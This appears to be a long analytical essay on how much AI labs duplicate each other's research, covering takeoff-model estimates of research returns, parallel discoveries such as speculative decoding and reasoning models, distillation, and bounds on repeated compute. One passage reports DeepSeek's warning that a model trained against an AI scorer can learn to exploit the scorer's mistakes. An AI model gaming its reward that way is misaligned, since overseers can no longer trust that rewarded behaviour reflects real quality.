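Most estimates of r in takeoff models go back to work at Epoch AI. Epoch AI compared growth in the number of people publishing relevant papers with growth in software efficiency for four areas of software, including computer vision. The median estimates were all above 1, but none was statistically distinguishable from 1. Epoch AI had only one average growth rate for progress in each area.

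The data for Stockfish, an open-source chess program, were much better. Measuring effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes gave an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

These estimates compare everyone's effort with everyone's progress, so the inputs and outputs come from roughly the same group. The data still include duplication. Two people who publish the same improvement add two authors to the effort but only one improvement to the output. Duplication didn't affect r if u stayed constant. If u fell by 10% each time the number of authors doubled, useful effort rose only 1.8-fold with each doubling, and an r of 1.4 based on author counts would correspond to about 1.65 based on useful effort.

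Stockfish comes closest to a real single developer, because its contributors work on one shared program. But its estimated r is lower than the other four, so secrecy between rivals can't be the only thing that keeps r low. Chess programs may be harder to improve.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson used these estimates to predict what would happen if AI took over AI research. They illustrate the argument with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two months and two papers, software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half and progress is accelerating. If it takes six, they need three months and progress is slowing.

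Every paper in this example contributes something new. Suppose instead that the two AI researchers repeat some of each other's work, so that only three of every four papers are new. They must then write four papers to get three new ones, which takes two months. The first doubling also took two months, so progress no longer accelerates. If a quarter of the first researcher's papers had also been redundant, both doublings would have taken longer, but the second would still have been faster.

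Eth and Davidson estimated that r would be roughly 0.5 to 2 with a fixed stock of chips. Their chart of progress after automation ignores diminishing returns to parallel researchers, which makes any acceleration or slowdown look too sharp. These diminishing returns, represented by λ, affect how quickly the pace changes even when r is known. In Davidson and Houlden's model, each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where p is λ times the share of progress that comes from cognitive labor. At their median values, p is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Ignoring the diminishing returns amounts to setting p to 1.

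| r | Change in doubling time at p = 1 | Change in doubling time at p = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 9% longer |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3% shorter |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 13% shorter |

Davidson and Houlden simulate a single AI developer, but their evidence on r comes from a whole field. They start with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and raise it to about 4 because better software also makes AI more capable and training methods applied after the main run add further gains. They then lower it to 1.2, mainly because chips would be fixed and software would be closer to its limits. None of these adjustments accounts for the move from a whole field to one company.

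The size of the company also affects the initial speed-up. Suppose the company employs a fifth of the researchers responsible for the field's recent progress. Replacing each of its researchers with 30 copies gives it six copies for every researcher in the field, rather than 30. The gain from having more researchers falls from 2.8 to 1.7 times, and the total speed-up from 15 to 9.4 times. The company also has only part of the field's computing power, which would lower the figure further. Davidson and Houlden's range for the speed-up, 2 to 32 times, is wide enough to cover this correction, but they leave it out of their central estimates.

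### Following the leading lab

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, avoids the problem of pooling by following the research and progress of one fictional company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are 3 to 9 months behind. For each stage of the takeoff, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need without help from AI, and then how much AI would speed them up.

Duplication by rivals does not affect a forecast of when the leading lab will reach a given capability. Suppose there are five equal labs, and the other four only rediscover what OpenBrain, the leader, already knows. Then 20% of the labs' combined research is useful, but OpenBrain advances just as fast as it would if the others did not exist. The waste still matters to investors and society, and would matter to a government considering merging the labs.

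The lag of 3 to 9 months doesn't show whether the rivals are only repeating OpenBrain's work. A lab can be six months behind overall and still have methods the leader lacks. If so, the leader would gain from a merger or a leak, but a model with one company can't be used to estimate how much.

Several of the same forecasters released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. It takes the leading project's computing power and staff as inputs and separates coding from "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. A shortage of computing power for experiments eventually limits the gains from better coding. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so it can speed up research without more parallel workers. With median settings, better taste alone isn't enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but it is in 38% of simulations.

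The model also needs an estimate of how fast software efficiency was growing in 2024. If some of that growth at the leading lab came from the work of rivals and academics, the model still counts it as the output of the lab's own staff and chips.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces the inputs to one figure for human labor and one for computing power. METR, which evaluates AI systems, assumes that people work only on the tasks AI can't yet do. If AI has automated a fraction f of the tasks, research output is

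(L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

where L is human labor, C is computing power, and α and ζ are exponents. With a single C, two labs that run the same experiment are indistinguishable from one lab that runs two different experiments. Duplication can enter only through the exponents or the overall scale of the equation.

| Model | Research that goes in | Progress that comes out | Where duplication enters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
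| *Takeoff speeds report* | the world's | the world's, used in the largest training run | exponent of 0.7 |
| Epoch AI | a field's authors, or tests of Stockfish | the same field's or program's | the data behind r |
| Forethought | automated researchers, with r from field data | AI software in general | the data behind r |
| Davidson and Houlden | one company's, with r from field data | one company's | λ of 0.6 and the data behind r |
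| *AI 2027* | the leading company's | the leading company's | no term for rivals' work |
| AI Futures Model | the leading project's | the leading project's | no term for rivals' work |

Models with several separate labs began to appear in 2026.

### One lab's inputs and everyone's progress

A constant u cancels out only if effort and progress are measured for the same group. Forecasters are tempted to combine data from different groups, because data on effort are easier to find for a single lab, while data on progress usually cover language models in general.

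Ho and Whitfill did this in 2025 using data on OpenAI. Its spending on computing power had grown about 3.7-fold a year since late 2022, and its staff about 2.3-fold. For progress, they used estimates that the training efficiency of language models was improving threefold a year. Giving computing power two thirds of the weight, they could calculate r as the growth rate of progress divided by the growth rate of inputs:

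r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The numbers in this formula are continuous growth rates, so 1.1 corresponds to a threefold increase per year. If AI supplies more and more labor but the number of chips stays fixed, only labor, a third of the inputs, grows, and the r that matters for an explosion is about 0.3.

Other forecasters have used similar data and reached very different results. One used the same growth in OpenAI's inputs but estimated algorithmic progress at 10-fold a year. Another, who argued that a software explosion is unlikely, estimated progress at threefold a year but thought it had required computing power to grow fivefold a year and labor threefold.

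| Progress per year | Growth in staff | Growth in computing power | r if only computing power counts | r if only staff count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 2.3-fold | 3.7-fold | 0.84 | 1.3 |
| 10-fold | 2.3-fold | 3.7-fold | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 5-fold | 0.68 | 1.0 |

Most of the disagreement is about how fast algorithms are improving. Even if that were settled, the estimates would still omit the people outside OpenAI whose ideas it used. The forecaster who assumed 10-fold progress acknowledged that comparing OpenAI's inputs with its own progress might be better. The data for that are much sparser, and it is hard to separate what a lab discovered from what it learned from others.

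An example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a lab's staff grows 2.3-fold a year but makes up only a fifth of the people whose work contributes to the lab's progress. The other four fifths work elsewhere, and their number grows 1.3-fold a year, so the total grows only 1.5-fold. If progress is threefold a year, r is 1.3 when calculated from the lab's own staff and 2.7 when calculated from the total.

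Ho and Whitfill think the true returns might be higher than their estimates, because the number of academic researchers and their computing power have probably grown more slowly than the labs'. If outside effort had grown at the same rate as the lab's, no correction would be needed, because the lab's effort would have been a constant fraction of the total. They also mention the counterargument that outside ideas may be less useful because it isn't clear that they will work at the scale of a frontier model. That would reduce the outsiders' share and therefore the correction. They caution that problems with the data could bias the estimates in either direction.

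The higher r still can't be applied directly to a lab that is the only one automating its research. In the example, doubling the lab's effort raises the total by only 20%, and its effort would have to grow more than fourfold before it contributed more than all the outsiders together. A forecast based on the lab's own inputs assumes that outside ideas will keep pace with the lab's growth, as they did when the data were collected. If the lab pulls far ahead, or its rivals become more secretive, it will have to discover more of those ideas itself and will progress more slowly than its record suggests.

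## The same AI methods found in several labs, 2022 to 2026

To correct for outside ideas, a forecaster would need to know which methods a lab invented, which it copied and which its rivals were also inventing. Labs don't publish this information. The public evidence is a few methods that appeared in several labs at known dates, and one statistical study of several hundred models.

### Speculative decoding

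A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chips must read all the model's parameters from memory, so they spend most of their time waiting for data. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, November 2022) described a way for Google to use that idle capacity. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the predictions at once, which takes about as long as producing one token.

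Guessing works because many tokens are easy to predict. In *Looking back at speculative decoding*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2024) give the example of a question about the square root of 7. A small model can copy the "7" from the question but may need the large model for the answer, 2.646.

The harder part is keeping the guesses from changing what the large model writes. Suppose the large model would choose "Steven" 70% of the time and "Quentin" 30%, while the small model chooses them 90% and 10%. The method always accepts a guess of "Quentin" because the small model chooses it too rarely. It accepts "Steven" with probability 0.7/0.9, or 78%, and otherwise replaces it with "Quentin". "Steven" then appears 0.9 × 0.78 = 70% of the time, exactly as it would without the small model.

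In February 2023 Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Google, published the same method in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*. Their rule for accepting guesses is identical, except that the letters p and q have swapped meanings. They wrote that they had worked "concurrently and independently" and that the core idea was the same. Leviathan and colleagues also called the DeepMind work independent in a later revision of their own paper.

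This is a clear case of parallel discovery, and it shows that groups can duplicate work even when they share an owner and have no commercial reason to hide it from each other. Both groups knew of a 2018 method that decoded several tokens in parallel but worked only if the model always chose the most likely token. The next step was probably fairly easy to find, as Ogburn and Thomas would have predicted.

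The second project still extended the method to a larger model running on more chips. The Google group had doubled or tripled the speed of a model with 11 billion parameters on a single chip. Chen and colleagues got a speed-up of 2 to 2.5 times on Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and ran on 16 chips. An ordinary small model would have been a poor choice for making the guesses, because spreading it over 16 chips makes it slower, so they trained an unusually wide one with only eight layers. If the two projects cost the same and half of DeepMind's work repeated Google's, the useful fraction u for the pair was 75%.

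Companies across the industry then adopted the method, and Google uses it for the AI-written summaries in its search engine. Without the papers, many of those companies would probably have paid to find it themselves.

### Reasoning models after o1

In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a model that writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards for good results. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on its first try, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

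Rivals learned from the announcement that the approach worked and that accuracy kept rising with more training and more time to think. OpenAI didn't disclose the training algorithm, the reward or the problems it had used. It published a few sample chains of thought but hid the raw reasoning from users, partly for "competitive advantage". In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison took this to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train their models on that reasoning.

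The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own recipe four months later in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers started with a model that had only learned to predict text and gave it problems with checkable answers. For each problem the model wrote 16 solutions, and a simple program scored each for a correct answer and the right format. Training then made the better solutions more likely, using the formula

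advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 solutions are correct and only correctness is rewarded, each correct one has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

The resulting model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the same AIME exam without human examples of reasoning. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek began again with a few thousand readable examples and added a reward for sticking to one language. It then trained the model on a selection of the model's own best answers and other text, about 800,000 samples in all according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). The last step was a final round of reinforcement learning.

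DeepSeek released the weights (the trained parameters) of R1 and several smaller models. It also advised against using a second AI model to score the reasoning, because the model in training can learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes. Other labs could skip testing that approach, or at least test it knowing what to look for.

R1 looks like replication, since DeepSeek released it after o1 had shown that the approach worked. This isn't certain, because OpenAI never published its method, so outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek rebuilt it or found another. DeepSeek's researchers had also published their training algorithm in 2024, before o1 came out. OpenAI may have helped unintentionally, since DeepSeek found many answers written by OpenAI's models in the web pages it had used for training. DeepSeek wrote that it had not deliberately included such text in the last phase of that training.

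Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published a paper on its Kimi k1.5 model in the same month. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) cites it with the subtitle "Scaling reinforcement learning with LLMs", so Moonshot was pursuing the same general approach. Both Chinese teams were following o1, but neither could have relied on the other's paper. They worked in parallel and each paid for any steps they had in common.

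How much money this duplication wastes depends on how much other labs spend to reproduce the method. Suppose OpenAI spent $100 million finding the method, including failed attempts, and two followers each spent $30 million solely on rediscovering the details. The total is $160 million and u is 63%. If OpenAI had published the full method and each follower had needed only $10 million to adapt it, the total would have been $120 million and u 83%.

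The total computation that went into developing OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 is unknown. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a tenth as much computation as training o1, but calls its figure for o1 a "speculative guesstimate". Both figures also leave out earlier experiments, where a lab following another's work would save the most.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had been testing unreleased models. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods.

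The companies didn't claim to have found the same weaknesses. If they found the same ones, this is parallel discovery of an important result. If they found different ones, both findings are new and only the search may have been duplicated. The companies also kept the exact dates secret, so outsiders can't tell how long one of them had its result before the other did.

A second discovery is unusually valuable here because one lab's success might have been a fluke or the product of an exceptional model. When two labs succeed within months of each other, a third can probably do it too, and it might not warn anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that American labs are not the only ones doing research, and both brought forward their own switch to newer encryption standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

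Two labs that compared their findings in confidence could also estimate how many weaknesses remain. Ecologists do something similar when they count fish by tagging a sample, releasing it and checking how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch. If lab A has found a weaknesses, lab B has found b, and c of them are the same, then

estimated total = a × b / c

If one lab has found 6 weaknesses, the other has found 4, and 3 of these are the same, the estimated total is 8. The labs have found 7 between them, so about one remains to be found. The estimate is too low if some weaknesses are much easier to find than others, because both labs will tend to find the easy ones.

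The same calculation would work for training methods. It would give the number of findable results that nobody has found yet, which lists of past duplicate discoveries can't. But labs would have to agree on when two methods count as the same and let someone compare their secrets.

### What 809 models can show about shared methods

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, made the broadest measurement of what labs have in common, using the 809 models mentioned earlier. They wanted to know how much of a model's performance comes from computing power, how much from progress common to the whole field and how much from techniques particular to one company. For each model, they collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and estimated the computation used in training from each model's size and the amount of text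 it was trained on. They then fitted the equation

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(computation) + period effect + company effect + remainder

The log-odds are ln(s/(1 − s)), where s is the score after a correction for guessing. The period effect measures how much better models released in the same few quarters do on average than models from the first period, once computation and company are taken into account. For the last period it is 0.69. Ten times as much computation raises the log-odds by 0.79, so shared progress was worth as much as multiplying computation by

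10^(0.69/0.79) ≈ 7.5

Differences between companies explained 14% to 18% of the variation in performance, and up to 34% in some smaller samples. DeepSeek used computation 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently.

These percentages describe why scores differ, so the other 82% to 86% isn't the proportion of methods that labs share. A method that every lab uses doesn't make scores differ. Shared progress explained only 3% to 10% of the differences, even though it was worth a 7.5-fold increase in computation.

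The 7.5 doesn't measure duplication either, because diffusion and rediscovery could produce the same number. Suppose ten labs all start using a method that doubles the value of their computation. In one case, a single lab spent $10 million discovering it and published a paper that the others could use for free. In another, each lab spent $10 million discovering it and kept it secret. Models improve by the same amount at the same time in both cases, so the period effect is the same, but u is 100% in the first case and 10% in the second.

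The company effects have a similar problem. If three companies secretly discover the same way of filtering data, all three will look more efficient than the rest, and the method will be counted as a separate proprietary advantage for each. Mertens and colleagues also count "teacher" models, whose outputs a company uses to train its own models, as part of that company's technology, so a company could look efficient because it had trained on a rival's outputs.

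The estimated shared gain of 7.5 times is also uncertain and is best treated as a rough average. Its 95% interval runs from about 3.6 to 16 times, counting only the uncertainty in the period effect. Among the 122 models from ten leading developers, the coefficients imply a gain of only 2.2 times, which is not statistically distinguishable from no gain. The gain is about 50 times for the larger half of those models and 1.7 times for the smaller half.

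Neither method described above would affect these results much. Speculative decoding makes a model faster without changing its answers, so it doesn't affect scores. The study excludes reasoning models because it has no data on how much computation they use while answering.

To tell whether a method spread between labs or was discovered independently, researchers would need to know when each lab began using it and whether that lab had already heard about it. Test scores don't provide this information, though a lab's internal records might.

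### How methods spread from lab to lab

Publishing papers is the simplest way to prevent duplication, and Epoch AI notes that the big labs still follow the academic literature. A paper can keep any team that hasn't started the same work from repeating it, though it comes too late for a team that has nearly finished, as DeepMind's had.

Open weights also help because anyone can run the model, study its design and build on it, though they don't come with the training data or a list of failed experiments. Labs keep changing their minds about releasing them. Baidu moved from closed to open models and cited DeepSeek as a reason. Meta, which had argued publicly for open models, reportedly planned to keep its next ones closed, at least at first. By April 2026, Alibaba also showed signs of moving toward closed releases.

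Researchers who change jobs take knowledge with them, including what failed, which seldom appears in papers. They move in both directions between rich and poor labs, but higher pay probably draws more of them to the rich ones. Epoch AI puts the salary of a junior researcher at around $350,000 at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. The leading American labs may therefore learn more from other labs through job changes than other labs learn from them.

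A lab can also train its model on a rival model's outputs, a practice loosely called distillation. It doesn't take much text, since about 4 billion tokens are enough to pass on many of R1's abilities. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distillation, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude models.

Models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 can come close to its performance, but small ones fall well short. R1 scores 79.8% on the AIME, a math exam, while a 32-billion-parameter model trained on its outputs scores 72.6% and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scores 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses that this kind of training, called distillation, reduces the computation a lab needs by several times.

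A lab that distills a rival's model gains an ability without learning the method behind it. The lab avoids repeating the research for now, but may have to do it later to surpass the model it copied. Epoch AI cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who argues that reasoning models typically still need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own.

Knowing that something works also saves effort, as it did with the transistor, but the news attracts more labs. Suppose a discovery costs $100 million and one rival is independently spending the same amount on it. If an announcement cuts the cost of following to $30 million but draws in five rivals, they spend $150 million in total, 50% more than the single rival would have spent. Something like this may have happened after o1, when labs were, in Epoch AI's words, "scrambling to figure out reasoning".

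### How long rivals take to catch up

The known gaps are short:

| Result | First release or paper | Next one | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speculative decoding | November 2022 | February 2023 | 2 to 3 months |
| Reasoning models | September 2024 | January 2025 | about 4 months |
| AlphaFold 2 | model release | near-reproduction by academics | within 7 months |
| Weaknesses in cryptography | undisclosed | undisclosed | unknown |

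DeepMind's group was already working on the method, so the first gap doesn't measure how long it took to catch up. The other two are closer to real replication times, but they come from famous successes, so labs that tried to reproduce o1 and gave up, or took two years, wouldn't appear in the table.

Part of any gap is unavoidable. Epoch AI points out that a follower who knew how to reproduce a closed model on the day of its release might still need three months to train its own. If that applied to reasoning models, the followers would have had about a month for research. They probably had longer, because they could add reinforcement learning to an existing model. DeepSeek, for example, had released the model underlying R1 in December 2024.

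The gap between releases also leaves out the time before the first release. Suppose a lab discovers a method in January and uses it secretly until it releases a model in September, and a rival releases a model using the same method the following January. The public gap is four months, but the rival might have spent the eight months before September trying to discover the method from scratch, without knowing that another lab had it. Labs can therefore duplicate a lot of work even when the gap between their releases is short.

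### Small secrets and expensive tests

Most methods that labs keep secret are probably much smaller advances than o1. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that every frontier company regularly discovers ways to get more out of the same amount of computation. He put many of these gains at a factor of about 1.2, some at about 2, and a very few at about 10. Eleven of the small gains multiplied together would roughly equal the 7.5-fold gain that Mertens and colleagues measured.

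If every lab is finding many small improvements and hiding them, some must be the same. Suppose there are 100 to find and each of five labs discovers 30 of them at random. On average, their 150 discoveries will include only about 83 different improvements, so about 45% will be duplicates. About 23 of each lab's 30 will also be known to at least one rival. The overlap would be greater if all five labs started with the easiest improvements, and smaller if their researchers favored different kinds of ideas.

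Large improvements present another difficulty, because some work only at large scale. Josephson's example is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to run. When it was introduced in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory wasn't much of a constraint and the benefits were not obvious. It later became important for large models. In his team's own tests on a small model, three methods that work at any scale reduced computation by a combined factor of about 3.5. He estimates that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, gives a gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale.

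If this is typical, a published result from a small laboratory won't settle whether a method is worth using, and every company that trains large models will have to run its own expensive tests. Publishing more, as the economist suggests, would then save less than it appears to. Tom Davidson, whose takeoff models appeared earlier, doubts that scale matters this much. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though labs have run fewer experiments at the largest scale of the day. Josephson replies that the leading labs' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which would have counted as large a few years ago.

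### Failed experiments leave no public record

Speculative decoding and o1 are well known because they succeeded, and a few famous cases like these, or those on Merton's list of independent discoveries, can make duplication look more common than it is. But when several labs find the same method and keep it secret, outsiders learn of the duplication only if at least two of the labs reveal it, which makes duplication look rarer.

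Failed experiments are probably the larger omission. Labs use most of their research compute for experiments, and many of the ideas they test don't work. Different teams are especially likely to try the same failed idea when it is an obvious one, because each new team finds it attractive and nobody has published a warning.

Suppose five labs each test 100 ideas, of which 60 are obvious ones that every lab tries and 40 are unique to that lab. The labs run 500 tests of 260 different ideas, so u, the number of different ideas divided by the number of tests, is 52%. Now suppose that five of the obvious ideas work and that the first lab to discover each one publishes it before any other lab has tested it. The other four labs can skip those five ideas, but that saves only 20 tests and raises u to 54%. The other 55 obvious ideas still fail in all five labs. If the labs also shared those failures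 and could trust each other's results, they would need only 260 tests and u would be 100%.

In this example, a historian who looked only at successful obvious ideas after the labs began publishing would find no duplication, although almost half of all tests were repeats. The real numbers could be quite different. Some failures are also worth repeating, because an idea may fail through a programming error or only at small scale. DeepSeek's report on reward models is useful partly because it explains why the approach failed, so other labs can judge whether they would have the same problem.

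## Parallel training runs and the computing power they repeat, 2024 to 2026

Failed experiments may leave no public record, but labs pay for the chips that run them, and some of those costs are known. The known costs put an upper limit on the share of research compute that could be repetition. For the five labs with the most computing power, the limit is about 72%. If they repeat only each other's final training runs, the limit is between 7% and 16%. The true share depends mainly on how many of their experiments are the same, which nobody outside the labs knows.

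### What research compute buys

Before a final training run, labs run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data (text that one model writes for another to learn from) and train models they never release (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Much of this work is meant to keep the final run from failing. In a scaling test, researchers train a series of small models by the same method and measure how performance improves with size. If the improvement is regular enough, they can predict how a full-sized model would perform. Anthropic has a Science of Scaling team for this. Its leader, Ted Moskovitz, describes the job in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* as working out "how to turn compute into smarter models".

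Suppose a lab tests each new method on three models, which take 0.1%, 1% and 10% as much computation as the final training run. Testing one method then takes 11.1% of the final run's computation, so testing ten takes more than the final run itself. A lab that uses nine times as much computation on experiments as on final runs could test about 80 methods for each final run.

The experiments behind important methods are also getting larger. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the computation used to develop each one. Among those that needed significant resources, the requirement doubled every year. At that rate, discovering a typical method takes eight times as much computation as it would have three years earlier, and the same increase applies when a second lab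 repeats the discovery.

### Final runs at three companies

MiniMax and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They didn't say how much of it went to final runs, so Denain and Wu estimated that from the models the companies had released:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

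Here "operations" means the total amount of arithmetic in the training run, and peak speed is how many operations a chip can do per second. Utilization is the fraction of that speed the chip actually reaches. For example, a run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations on chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second needs 3.4 million chip-hours at 25% utilization. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs $6.7 million.

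Companies rarely publish their utilization or what they pay per chip-hour. Denain and Wu assumed that utilization was usually between 15% and 35% for most training and lower for reinforcement learning, and that a chip-hour usually cost between $1.50 and $3. The run in the example could therefore cost from $3.6 million to $17 million. To allow for this uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values. They also matched each company's spending to models it released a quarter later, because a lab pays for research some months before the model comes out.

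| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

All three figures have wide error bars. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train (90% interval). Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% (90% interval, 6.4% to 23.5%). This share is probably too low, because the total still includes the experiments that led to Hailuo.

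If followers could skip most of the leaders' experiments, they would probably spend a larger share on final runs than the leaders do. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to test it.

Shares of spending also differ from shares of computation, because chips sit idle more often during experiments while researchers fix errors and restart failed jobs. If OpenAI's experiments achieved half the utilization of its final runs, the final runs would account for 17.5% of its research computation rather than 9.6%.

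### How much computing power the labs have

AI chips vary in speed, so Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents. One unit is the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a widely used data-center chip, and a chip twice as fast counts as two. In September 2026 Epoch AI published these estimates of what five labs were using at the end of 2025:

| Lab | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
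| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

The total is about 6.1 million. Epoch AI estimates that 1 million would be enough for dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once. OpenAI has disclosed how much electricity its data centers can draw, which makes its capacity easier to estimate. Google's and Meta's capacity is harder to estimate because they also use their chips for other things, such as recommending posts and, in Google's case, renting computing power to customers.

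The five labs probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million were running, and the labs had 38% of them. If installation takes six months, about 12 million were running, and the labs had 51%. Other companies used the rest for work such as smaller language models, image generation, biology and recommendations.

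The labs' share of the world's AI computing capacity is probably rising. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. OpenAI's capacity quadrupled in 2025, and in May 2026 Epoch AI expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's capacity to grow about as fast in 2026. If all five labs' capacity grew at that rate, they would have about 46% of the world's running capacity by the end of 2026.

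More recent figures come from the accounts Anthropic published in October 2026, before a planned stock market listing. The company spent $8.9 billion on computing power in the first half of the year. Most of that went to research and less than a third to serving customers, as Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic therefore spent more on research compute in those six months than the $4.1 billion Epoch AI gives for all of 2025. In the third quarter, it spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

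### An upper bound on repeated computation

Suppose that OpenAI, the largest of the five labs, never repeats its own work, and that the other four do nothing OpenAI hasn't also done. Only OpenAI's 1.743 million units then add anything to the total of 6.127 million:

largest possible repeated share = 1 − 1.743/6.127 ≈ 72%

The useful fraction u would be 28%, so the repeated share would be at most 72%. The true share must be lower, since the other four large labs have surely tried some things that OpenAI hasn't. The bound doesn't depend much on the exact capacities. Any combination of values within Epoch AI's intervals gives a bound between 56% and 78%, and five labs of equal size would give 80%.

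If instead every experiment were different but the final runs were interchangeable, one lab's finished model would have been enough for everyone. Final runs account for between 9.6% and 22.6% of research spending at the three companies Denain and Wu studied. In that case, at most 72% of that spending would be repetition, or between 7% and 16% of all research compute.

To cover the cases in between, let f be the share of research compute that goes to final runs. Let a be the fraction of the smaller labs' final runs that repeats the largest lab's work, and b the same fraction for their experiments. Then

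repeated share = 0.72 × [f × a + (1 − f) × b]

With completely redundant final runs (a = 1), this gives:

| Smaller labs' experiments that repeat the largest lab's | Repeated share if f = 9.6% | Repeated share if f = 22.6% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7% | 16% |
| A quarter | 23% | 30% |
| Half | 39% | 44% |
| All | 72% | 72% |

The share of computing power that rival labs repeat depends mostly on whether they ran the same experiments before their final training runs. Overlap in those experiments can change the estimate by 55 to 65 percentage points. Overlap in the final runs is the most visible kind of repetition, but it can change the estimate by no more than 16 points.

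### Problems with the bound

Epoch AI's capacity figures include chips used to serve users rather than for research. OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between the two in 2025. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving users, so about 60% went to research. If the other three labs divided theirs evenly, the bound based on research compute alone would be 73%. If Meta and SpaceXAI instead used 80% for research, it would be 76%. Excluding the chips that serve users changes the bound little because it depends only on the largest lab's share of the total.

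The figures also describe the end of the year, when some labs had much more computing power than they had used on average during the year. Anthropic had 68% of OpenAI's capacity by then, but its bill for the whole year was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's. Reducing Anthropic's capacity to match that ratio would lower the bound to 69%.

The shares for final runs are a bigger problem because they come from OpenAI in 2024 and two much smaller Chinese companies, with no comparable figures for the other four labs in the calculation. If final runs took 40% of research compute at all five labs, for example, completely redundant final runs would make up 29% of the total instead of 7% to 16%.

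The bound is too low for the whole industry because it leaves out smaller developers. Including other labs with a combined 2 million units would raise it to 79%. The five labs may also be getting closer in size, which would raise their own bound toward 80%. Even if Anthropic spent no more in the fourth quarter of 2026 than in the third, its total for the year would be nearly $29 billion, or 57% of the roughly $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend, up from just over 40% in 2025.

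In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs publish how they divide their computing power, which may lead to better data. Anthropic estimated that in one week in July, about 6% of its research compute went to safety work and about 12% to research led by AI, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

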